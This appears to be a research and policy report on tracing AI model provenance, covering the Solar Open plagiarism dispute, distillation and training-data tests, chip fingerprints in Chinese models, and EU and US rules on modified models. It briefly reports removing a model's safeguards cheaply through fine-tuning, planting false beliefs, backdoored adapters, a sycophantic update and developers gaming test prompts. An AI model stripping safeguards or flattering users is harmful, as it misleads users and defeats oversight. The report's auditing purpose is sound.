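A public accusation in South Korea in January 2026 shows the risk of interpreting a similarity score without controls. The government was funding five teams to build national AI models and planned to eliminate one that month. The teams had to train their models from scratch, and the science ministry judged this by evidence such as random starting weights and complete training records, according to KoreaTechDesk. One team, the startup Upstage, had presented a 100-billion-parameter model called Solar Open on 30 December.

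On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, the chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, posted an analysis claiming that Solar Open was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The main evidence was that the two models had similar *LayerNorm* weights. A LayerNorm layer brings activations to a standard size, then multiplies each one by a learned number. Ko compared the two models' lists of these numbers by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Press reports, including Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, give the similarity as 96.8%. Sionic AI's later reanalysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives it as 0.99.

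Upstage replied the next day at a public meeting in Seoul, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and saved checkpoints. The logs showed the model's errors starting high and gradually falling, as they would in a model trained from random weights. Kim also argued that LayerNorm weights are similar in all language models, and compared the accusation to finding that two English dictionaries have similar contents. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*, Upstage's own analysis used the Pearson correlation instead and found no match.

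Kim also responded to suspicions about Solar Open's tokenizer and code. About 80,000 of the tokenizer's 196,000 entries, or 41%, also appear in GLM's. Kim said that tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70% of their entries. Ko had also claimed that Upstage reused Zhipu's training code, and Kim replied that Zhipu had never published it. Upstage had used some open-source code for running the model, which the licence allowed, and it corrected the attribution.

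One of Upstage's arguments was weaker than it sounded, because it relied on a figure that measures only how much of the model LayerNorm accounts for. Kim said that the LayerNorm weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model. There are two LayerNorm layers of 4,096 numbers in each of 47 blocks, which comes to about 385,000 numbers out of 100 billion. Digital Today reports a further claim that the other 99.9996% is therefore completely different from other models, and some coverage even described 0.0004% as the share of parameters that matched. The figure shows that Ko's main evidence covered very little of the model, but it doesn't indicate whether the rest matched.

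Ko apologised within two days of the accusation. According to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, he accepted that the cosine similarity of layer values is not enough to conclude that two models share weights. The science minister praised both sides for an open technical debate. Yoo (2026) notes in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the episode also raised the question of whether the state should keep paying for home-grown models.

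### Why the cosine was high

LayerNorm weights usually start at 1 and remain mostly positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Take the vectors (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9), which have exactly opposite patterns. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.1 + 1.0 \times 1.0 + 1.1 \times 0.9}{0.9^2 + 1.0^2 + 1.1^2} = \frac{2.98}{3.02} \approx 0.99$$

The Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's mean before comparing them. This leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and the correlation is −1.

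More generally, if two vectors have the same mean $m$, the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $r$, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{m^2 + r s^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

When the standard deviation $s$ is small compared with the mean $m$, the cosine is close to 1 whatever the correlation. For example, if the correlation is zero and $s$ is 23% of $m$, the cosine is 0.95.

Sionic AI found roughly this when it repeated the analysis with controls. It compared Solar Open and GLM with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model of the same width.

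| Pair | Relation | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | In dispute | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Base model and fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The cosine was no higher for the disputed pair than for the unrelated ones. It barely depended on which layers Sionic AI compared, averaging 0.95 for layers in the same position and 0.94 for layers in different positions. If a model had been copied, the cosine should be noticeably higher for layers in the same position. The correlations were 0.013 and 0.011, below the roughly 0.016 that chance typically produces between unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers.

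Sionic AI also considered whether INTELLECT-3 matched GLM perfectly only because its developer had left the LayerNorm weights unchanged. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of these weights in each of the first three layers, but so slightly that the correlation stayed close to 1.

The reanalysis removes the evidence for the accusation, and a correlation near zero makes an ordinary fine-tune of GLM unlikely. These results don't prove that Solar Open is independent, since Sionic AI had only one true derivative for comparison and examined less than a thousandth of a percent of the weights. The company concludes that LayerNorm can't settle the question and recommends HuRef and REEF. Upstage's logs and checkpoints are more direct evidence, because they cover the training itself. But the Phi comparison would have exposed the mistake before anyone made an accusation, and it needed only a public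 model and the calculation Ko had already done.

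## Checking claims about teachers, data and hardware

A developer can truthfully say that its model shares no weights with a competitor's model and still have trained it on that model's answers, on undisclosed data or on restricted chips. Tests that compare weights to see whether one model descends from another don't check for any of this. An auditor has to examine the model's behaviour, the developer's training records, or traces of the starting values that remain in the trained weights.

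### Why distillation need not show in the weights

In distillation, a *student* model learns to produce a *teacher* model's answers. The student receives only text, so nothing makes its hidden units correspond to the teacher's, and a weight test can correctly classify the two models as independent.

A student model picks up some of its teacher's habits, such as sentence patterns. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students answer the questions used in their distillation with unusual certainty, giving many tokens a probability close to 1. An auditor with a list of suspected questions could check whether the student answers them with more certainty than it answers new ones.

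Some student models identify themselves as another model. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) uses adversarial prompts to elicit such answers. These answers alone are weak evidence of distillation, because a model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from chatbot conversations posted on the web.

Two models can also resemble each other because they share training data, even when neither taught the other. Chang and colleagues encountered this problem with Nemotron and Qwen.

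### Identifying the teacher

*Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that an auditor can't reliably identify a student model's teacher from how similar their answers are, or from how well a model predicts the text. A student may give high probability to a model's answers simply because they are easy to predict.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this by comparing the student with an earlier checkpoint from the same family. They collect each candidate teacher's answers to a set of prompts and compute

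$$s_k = \ell_R(y_k) - \ell_S(y_k)$$

Here $y_k$ is an answer from candidate $k$, and $\ell$ is the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ comes from either the reference model $R$ or the student $S$. A lower $\ell$ means a better prediction. Suppose the student's $\ell$ is 0.9 for candidate A's answers and 0.6 for B's, while the reference's is 1.4 and 0.7. The student predicts B's answers better than A's, but so does the reference. Subtracting the student's $\ell$ from the reference's gives a score of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is the more likely teacher.

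The researchers distilled small models from three teachers and kept the 19 that had improved. The score identified the right teacher among four candidates for all 19, while the small model's own probabilities alone identified it for two. The score also identified DeepSeek's R1 among ten candidates for all seven public models tested that were openly trained on R1's answers.

When the researchers removed R1's written reasoning and kept only its final answers, the method failed on all seven. Many commercial services hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the method may fail for the teachers whose owners most want to detect distillation.

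Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher is also harder than choosing the best match. Rawat and colleagues set a minimum gap between the top two scores to decide this. The threshold that worked best on their own students was right in 85.5% of those cases but only 53.6% of cases with public models, where guessing would give 50%. Resetting the threshold with other students of R1 raised accuracy on the public models to 92.9%. In the controlled tests, thresholds set without any students of the true teacher led to false accusations for five of the 19 students. An auditor should therefore distil a few models from the suspected teacher and use them to set the threshold.

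Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, build this calibration into the test. They train some *shadow models* on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then use the shadow models' scores to convert the suspect's score into a p-value. The test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02, but the study used only one teacher and small suspect models of a single design. An auditor who calculates the p-value by ranking would need at least 49 independent shadow models to reach 0.02, and training that many large models would be expensive.

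A developer may train a student model much further after distillation and before release. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 12 public models that various groups had trained further after distillation from R1. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five of these tags, and compares the student's counts with those of each candidate teacher. It then adjusts each candidate's similarity to the student for how similar the other candidates usually are to that candidate.

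SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 models on each of four prompt sets, and did not attribute the two original base models to R1. On mathematics prompts, Rawat and colleagues' method did equally well when its reference model came from before the distillation, but identified R1 for only three of the 12 when the reference had already learned from R1. On conversational prompts, the method identified R1 for at most four models, even with the pre-distillation reference.

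SCOUT can also name no teacher, which means only that the current text doesn't clearly favour any candidate. The model may still have learned from one of them at an earlier stage.

A teacher model can be harder to identify when it is a new version. Ko, Lee and colleagues trained a system to recognise which of five model families wrote a text (*Who's Behind the Text?*, 2026). Its accuracy was 99.7% on familiar subjects and model versions, but 74.3% when both were new. The system also correctly identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested.

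A developer may use several teachers, or have one model rewrite another's answers. Rawat and colleagues don't know which of the two models their method would identify in the second case.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

American AI companies and officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale. The companies look for distillation mainly in account records. According to Rawat and colleagues, the companies check for patterns in request metadata, linked IP addresses and other signs in their infrastructure. Such records can show that someone collected many answers, but not which model, if any, the collector trained on them. Outsiders usually can't check the records.

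Published documents can connect the answers to a model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) is a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described taking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

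These accounts come from the people who did the work, so there is little reason to doubt them. But they describe particular projects and don't establish how much distillation contributed to the leading Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models.

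Evidence from the models is more tentative. In the clearest result, Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version and found that DeepSeek's R1 was by far the best match. The dates also fit, since DeepSeek released R1 between the two versions.

O1 and the QwQ preview were near the top of the list for R1 itself. The reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model. A second test used o1's tendency to write unusual Unicode characters. This sign was more than ten times as strong in R1 as in models the researchers had distilled from o1. That could reflect much heavier training on o1's output or a poor reference model.

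The method also ranked R1 and the QwQ preview highest as candidate teachers for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was the very old GPT-2 XL, and the researchers consider the result highly uncertain. An auditor who took the R1 result as proof against DeepSeek would have to take this one as proof against OpenAI. The researchers, one of whom works at OpenAI, describe all these case studies as preliminary.

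### Testing the order of the training data

Models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this to test whether a model comes from a particular training run. They take a sample of texts $x_i$ from the run, with their positions $t_i$ in the training order, and compute the rank correlation

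$$r = \rho\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)},\ t_i\right)$$

The reference is an unrelated model, which corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the original developer shuffled the data at random, an independent model's scores can't depend on the order, whatever data that model learned from. The test therefore gives an exact p-value even if the two models share training data.

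The correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With $n$ texts, chance produces correlations of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A correlation of 0.01 is no larger than chance would produce with 10,000 texts, but ten times as large as chance would produce with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with published training orders. The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ for all but six of them. In the three weakest cases, further training had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also works through an online service, even one that returns only tokens instead of probabilities.

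An auditor can use the same calculation to check a developer's statement about data. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a large text collection with the duplicates removed. But its scores followed the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, so the documentation was almost certainly wrong.

This test requires the developer to provide training texts and their order, which many developers are reluctant to disclose. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest releasing the order of only some texts, such as the Wikipedia articles. A match shows that the training run included those texts, but it doesn't rule out the use of others.

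A dishonest developer could also score the texts with the finished model and invent an order that fits. To prevent this, the auditor should ask for a cryptographic hash of the order before training starts. The developer can't later change the order without changing the hash.

### Re-running part of a declared training run

In *proof of training data*, the developer declares a complete training run, and an auditor checks whether that run could have produced the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) defines the developer's record as the data in order, the training settings and a series of saved checkpoints. The auditor can load one checkpoint, train it on the next segment of data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. Chips don't always round numbers identically, so the auditor has to allow for small differences.

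A developer could fake a record by presenting the finished model as the starting point of a run that changed nothing. The auditor therefore has to check that the starting weights were random, for example by regenerating them from a declared seed. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises a related concern, that the developer could first train on a private dataset and start the declared run from the result.

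Repeating a whole training run takes as much compute as the original, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls this unworkable for large models. Re-running only a sample of segments takes less compute but can miss a falsified one. If a developer splits a run into 100 segments and falsifies five, an auditor who re-runs ten at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one of the five. For DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, re-running those ten segments would take about 266,000 GPU-hours.

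| Check | What the developer hands over | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Training-order test | Some training texts, their order, and access to the model | That there was no other data |
| Re-running a sample | Checkpoints, settings and data for the chosen segments, and the starting weights | That the other segments are genuine |
| Re-running everything | The whole record | That no additions were small enough to fall within the tolerance |

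Developers are unlikely to publish such records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests encrypted checkpoints and outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy.

### Traces of the chips in the starting weights

Developers also disclose little about hardware. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no public information about the training chips for more than 40% of the site's 4,000 most downloaded models.

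On 12 November 2026, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published a way to recover some of this information from a model's weights. The report, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, concludes that four Chinese companies have had access to Blackwell chips, which require a US licence for export to China.

The method depends on how software fills a model with random numbers before training. A starting number called the *seed* determines these numbers, and the chip divides the work among parallel *threads*. With three threads, the first fills positions 1, 4, 7 and so on. With four, it fills positions 1, 5, 9 and so on. Chips with different numbers of threads therefore put the same random numbers in different positions, even when the seed is the same. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026)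 gives the thread counts.

| NVIDIA chips | Threads | Chinese models that match |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper: H100 SXM, H200, H800 | 270,336 | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and K2.5, MiniMax-M2.7, Ling-3.0-flash |
| Blackwell: B200, B300 | 303,104 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 |
| Blackwell: GB200, GB300 | 311,296 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, Ling-3.1-flash |

Training changes most weights, but some, such as those for tokens that never appeared in the training text, stay almost exactly at their starting values, and others remain weakly correlated with them. Unemployment Labs searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced these traces, then tested that combination on weights it had left out of the search. The lab also reproduced the patterns of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on real Blackwell chips.

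The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some would match well by luck. Unemployment Labs expects the best match from luck alone to reach about 8 sigma (eight standard deviations above the average). The strongest matches for the six Blackwell models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, so luck can't explain them.

A high sigma doesn't rule out other hardware with the same number of threads. Unemployment Labs found one alternative, a specially configured AMD chip that is also restricted from export to China. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it checked 377 values that NVIDIA and AMD chips calculate differently. The published weights matched NVIDIA's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The test was inconclusive for the other five models, but using AMD chips for them would have required an unusual configuration across a whole cluster.

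The method also agreed with the developer's public statement for all 24 models whose hardware was known. With 24 correct results, the true error rate could be as high as about 12%, but the physical tests and the strength of the matches make a rate that high unlikely.

Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro have the same seed, and Unemployment Labs suggests that K3.1-Pro may be K3 with further post-training. The seed alone doesn't prove this, since a developer can start two separate runs from one seed. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's would help check, because the difference should be small if K3.1-Pro is a fine-tune. Some tests of whether one model descends from another assume that unrelated models have independently drawn starting weights. Such a test could wrongly link models from two companies that used the same software, model design and default seed, even if neither copied the other.

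The fingerprint identifies the chip that created the starting weights, not the chips that trained them. Most of Kimi K2.7-Code's weights match Hopper, and a small part match Blackwell. A Hopper fingerprint therefore doesn't rule out later work on Blackwell, and a company could create weights on Blackwell and train them elsewhere.

Training software normally creates the weights at the start of a run, on the machines that will do the training, so it is reasonable to infer that Blackwell chips trained the six models. Unemployment Labs says its evidence supports this but does not prove it. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* goes further, calling the work strong evidence of training on those chips.

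Unemployment Labs also estimates that the runs each used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match supports the arithmetic, but the Blackwell estimates assume that the same chips created and trained the weights.

Even proof of training on Blackwell chips wouldn't show that anyone broke export law. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) explains that Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad. A White House adviser had already said that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, gained access to advanced NVIDIA chips in Thailand. The weights contain no information about where the chips were or who owned them.

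Other researchers can repeat the search without the developers' help because the weights are public. They could test the method more rigorously on models whose hardware only the developers know, since the hardware for the 24 known cases was already public.

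## Giving regulators an account of what changed between versions

Regulators usually rely on the company that changed a model to tell them how it changed. Several laws and official guidelines already tie a company's duties to how much a model differs from an earlier one. None of the five in the table requires anyone to compare the models' internals.

| Rule | What the company must show | To whom | Comparing internals |
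|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Whether modifying another company's model took more than a third of the original training compute | The EU's AI Office, on request, once the company counts as a provider | Unmentioned |
| EU Code of Practice | That a new model is no riskier than a reference model, if the company wants lighter duties | The AI Office | Allowed |
| California's SB 53 | The uses and limits of a new or "substantially modified" model and, for large developers, its assessed risks | The public | Unmentioned |
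| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public | Unmentioned |
| US rules on medical devices | Which changes the maker plans and how it will test them | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in advance | Unmentioned |

### The EU's one-third test

Under the EU's AI Act, the *provider* of a general-purpose model has to document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of the result. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the amount of computation:

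$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the original developer trained a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is $10^{25}$. A fine-tune that uses $10^{21}$ operations uses one ten-thousandth of that, however much it changes the model's behaviour. Yet $10^{21}$ operations is enough to train a 100-billion-parameter model on about 1.7 billion tokens, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Researchers have planted false beliefs in smaller models with 40,000 synthetic documents.

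A company that can't find out or estimate the original compute uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ operations, the threshold is a third of that figure, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. The same fine-tune is still about 3,300 times too small to reach it. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of $10^{23}$.

Removing a model's safeguards can cost very little. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a congressional report in which the refusal rate of an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, $4,400 buys about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, roughly 1/3,000 of a $10^{25}$-operation threshold.

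Distillation can also change a model substantially with little compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but it counts the compute used to generate the teacher's answers if they aren't publicly accessible and the model has systemic risk.

The test can also err in the other direction. If a company adds $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations of training in Finnish to a model that took $3 \times 10^{23}$ to train, the added training exceeds the threshold even if little else about the model changes.

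The Commission uses compute for practical reasons. Companies can estimate it fairly easily, whereas a test of behaviour would require people to agree on which behaviours count and then measure them in a huge number of fine-tunes. The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a company that reports $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations may have used as many as $1.17 \times 10^{25}$. A company below the threshold may still have duties under the Act if it builds the model into a product.

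The Commission expected few modifications to pass the threshold at first, but Cursor's Composer 2.5 may be one that does. Cursor's post-training reportedly took 85% of the total compute. If the remaining 15% went to the original training of Kimi K2.5, the modification used nearly six times as much compute as the original training.

A company that passes the threshold must document only its modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks.

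The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents one third as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider, but the guidelines call the figure indicative and allow for case-by-case assessment. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A model diff could therefore matter in principle, by helping to show that a small fine-tune greatly changed a model's capabilities or systemic risk, or that a large one changed almost nothing.

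The one-third test doesn't apply when a provider updates its own model. The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic therefore doesn't create a new model, but the provider must still keep its documentation up to date.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that providers of models with systemic risk can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report for each such model. The report describes how the model differs from the provider's others, which versions exist, and how their risks and evaluation scores compare.

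The provider has to update this report if it has reason to believe its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities or tendencies. If the change is deliberate, the provider has to finish the update before the changed model goes on the market. Each update includes a changelog, which covers changes to the report rather than to the model.

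A new model qualifies for lighter duties if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. For each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks, the provider has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk.
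- It knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

A provider that meets these conditions doesn't need an independent outside evaluation of that risk. If it meets them for every risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates that its most capable models would otherwise need.

The third condition comes closest to requiring a model diff, but it covers only *known* differences. A provider that never looks inside its models will know of fewer differences than one that does, and the exemption removes the outside evaluator who might have found the rest. Samwald and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring a wide safety margin for uncertainty and a written justification. The AI Office could go further by asking how the provider searched for differences and whether the same search finds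 a known change in a test model.

The reference model may be poorly understood. It must normally have completed a full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without one if there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a new model is no riskier than a reference model that was never fully assessed, that is only weak evidence that the new model is safe.

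For full evaluations, the Code provides for the access needed for internal comparison. Evaluators, including outside ones, should receive activations, logits and other technical details "as appropriate", along with the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have enough time, with at least 20 business days being appropriate for most risks. Evaluators could use this access to compare two versions, but they are not required to.

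### American rules on modified models

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer, so the model in the EU example would fall outside it. When a developer deploys a new model of this size, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, it has to publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

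The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers instead have to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One developer could use compute and another benchmark scores, so the same update might require a report from one but not the other. A developer could also use a model diff.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same idea of substantial modification, so it leaves the same gap.

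The FDA has a more detailed system for changes to medical AI. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* when it seeks authorisation for a device. The plan describes the intended changes and the method for making and testing each one. It also compares the benefits and risks of the device with and without the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

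Such a plan suits software that detects fractures on X-rays, because the manufacturer can specify in advance how many fractures an update may miss. A general-purpose model has too many uses to list, and the most worrying changes may be unplanned. A regulator could still borrow the idea by asking developers to state, before they train an update, what it should change. A later diff would separate expected changes from unexpected ones.

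The 2022 law also limits gradual drift. Manufacturers often get a new device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, not with one changed later under the plan.

### Tracing models built on Chinese weights

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives, want to know which model a product was built on, rather than how its versions differ. They investigated the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. They released their findings on 20 November 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

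Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the chairmen's 12 recommendations include a standard for establishing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" listing the components of an AI product. They would also bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. Congress would have to pass legislation to enact most of these proposals.

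The chairs argue in the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published, that a model is harder to trace than equipment because it can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". Composer 2 supports their point, since the public learned of its Chinese base model only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash told the committees that it had authorised and deployed 25 Chinese model families on a significant scale, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.

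The Trump administration is considering a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that officials have discussed making American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, to discourage reliance on those models without new restrictions.

Critics of such screening had already argued that country of origin is a poor proxy for risk. One of them, the newsletter siliconsandstudio, points out that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. A model that runs on a company's own machines also doesn't automatically send data to its original developer. A buyer who checks only nationality could still install a backdoored adapter from a domestic supplier. Townsend (2026), in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?*, reports Cisco research showing that a country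 label can also hide a model's upstream dependencies, such as Nemotron's dependence on Qwen.

The chairs have some evidence that a model's origin matters. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Comparisons of Qwen with Western models have also found features that promote the Chinese Communist Party's positions. These findings justify testing particular models for particular behaviours, but they don't show that every model built on Chinese weights is unsafe or that the behaviours survive fine-tuning. In July, the chairs had themselves called for "risk-based safeguards" and tailored rules for sensitive uses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

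Any provenance standard would have to define what it means for one model to be built on another. A definition based on descent from a parent's weights would leave out an American model trained from scratch on a Chinese model's answers. The standard would also have to settle whether a model ever stops counting as Chinese. Cursor may have done enough training to become the provider of Composer 2.5 under the EU's test, but the model would still count as derived from Kimi under a rule based on descent. The EU's test assigns responsibility for a model, while the House proposals would help customers and agencies find every product that a fault in one base model could affect.

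### What a difference report should contain

A bill of materials could list a model's parent but wouldn't show how the two models behave differently. A *difference report* would give regulators that information. It would work for comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, as well as two versions of one product.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Versions and reference | Checksums and dates of all the models, system prompts and settings, who chose the reference and why |
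| Access | Whether the examiner had answers, logits, activations, weights or training data, for how long, and what the developer refused to provide |
| Methods | Prompts, software, random seeds, and the thresholds set before the work began |
| Control pairs | Results of the same methods on an unchanged model and on earlier routine updates |
| Confirmed differences | How often each version shows the behaviour, with margins of error |
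| Unconfirmed differences | Leads from the models' internals or from a few replies, and what happened when the examiner tested them |
| Areas not examined | Languages, tools, lengths of conversation and kinds of risk that the work left out |

Suppose an examiner uses 1,000 different prompts to ask two versions of a model to delete records that an accountant needs. The old version complies with 3% of the requests and the new one with 9%. The report should give both rates, not only the difference. It would list a confirmed difference of 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points, and add that neither of the last two routine updates had changed the rate by more than 1 point.

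The same examiner may find that a latent for financial fraud has become more active, and that steering with it makes the model write evasive replies. If the unmodified model gives no evasive replies in 3,000 attempts, the examiner should list this as an unconfirmed difference, which gives the regulator a lead without accusing the developer of something the model hasn't done. If the examiner worked only in English and without tools, the last part of the report should state both limits, so that nobody mistakes a lack of findings in other languages for a clean result.

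A report on what changed mainly helps a regulator focus. An agency with a small technical staff can't fully evaluate every update, but it can check a short list of differences and ask why they arose. The report also measures the size of a behavioural change directly, which the compute tests don't do. For a company that uses the model in its own product, the list shows which of its safety tests to repeat.

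A developer can already supply some of this account voluntarily, as Anthropic has done by including model diffing in its system cards. But those accounts cover only what the developer chose to examine and publish. With a standard set of headings, readers could at least see what was left out.

### Access, secrecy and reproducibility

The examiner's access determines how much the report can cover. The models' answers alone are enough for the confirmed differences. Activations and weights would add leads, but developers have good reason to guard them, since a stolen copy of the weights can't be recovered. The Code therefore pairs deeper access with security measures. An examiner could run the comparison on the developer's machines and take away only the results, but would then have to confirm that the models there match the deployed versions.

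Trade secrets justify limiting publication more than they justify withholding the report from a regulator. A list of boosted tokens or changed latents can reveal what a developer trained its model on. In the EU, signatories must already give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and the Commission must keep confidential business information secret. California lets developers redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. A difference report could follow the same pattern, with the confirmed differences and unexamined areas made public and the latents and training details kept confidential. The test prompts should also stay confidential, because a developer could train the next version to pass them.

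A developer can make a change look small by choosing which earlier version to use as the reference. If the rate of compliance with harmful requests rises by 1 percentage point in each of ten successive versions, every report will show a change that is easy to dismiss, although the total is 10 points. A developer could also choose an unusually bad old version to make the new one look like an improvement. The regulator should therefore choose the reference, or require comparisons with both the version that the update replaces and the last version that received a full assessment. The latter would work much like the FDA's fixed point of comparison.

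Some findings are hard to reproduce. Because a crosscoder's latents can vary with the random seed, a regulator who repeated the work might not find the latent the report describes, and couldn't tell whether the examiner had made a mistake. Confirmed differences don't have this problem if they rest on the replies of unmodified models, because the regulator can send the same prompts and count the results. Findings from a model's internals should come with the trained dictionary and the code, so that the regulator can at least rerun the final steps.

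The samples also have to be large enough. The Code requires at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a behaviour appears in 9% of replies, a sample of five would contain no example of it about 62% of the time. To check the rise from 3% to 9%, the regulator would need hundreds of replies from each version.

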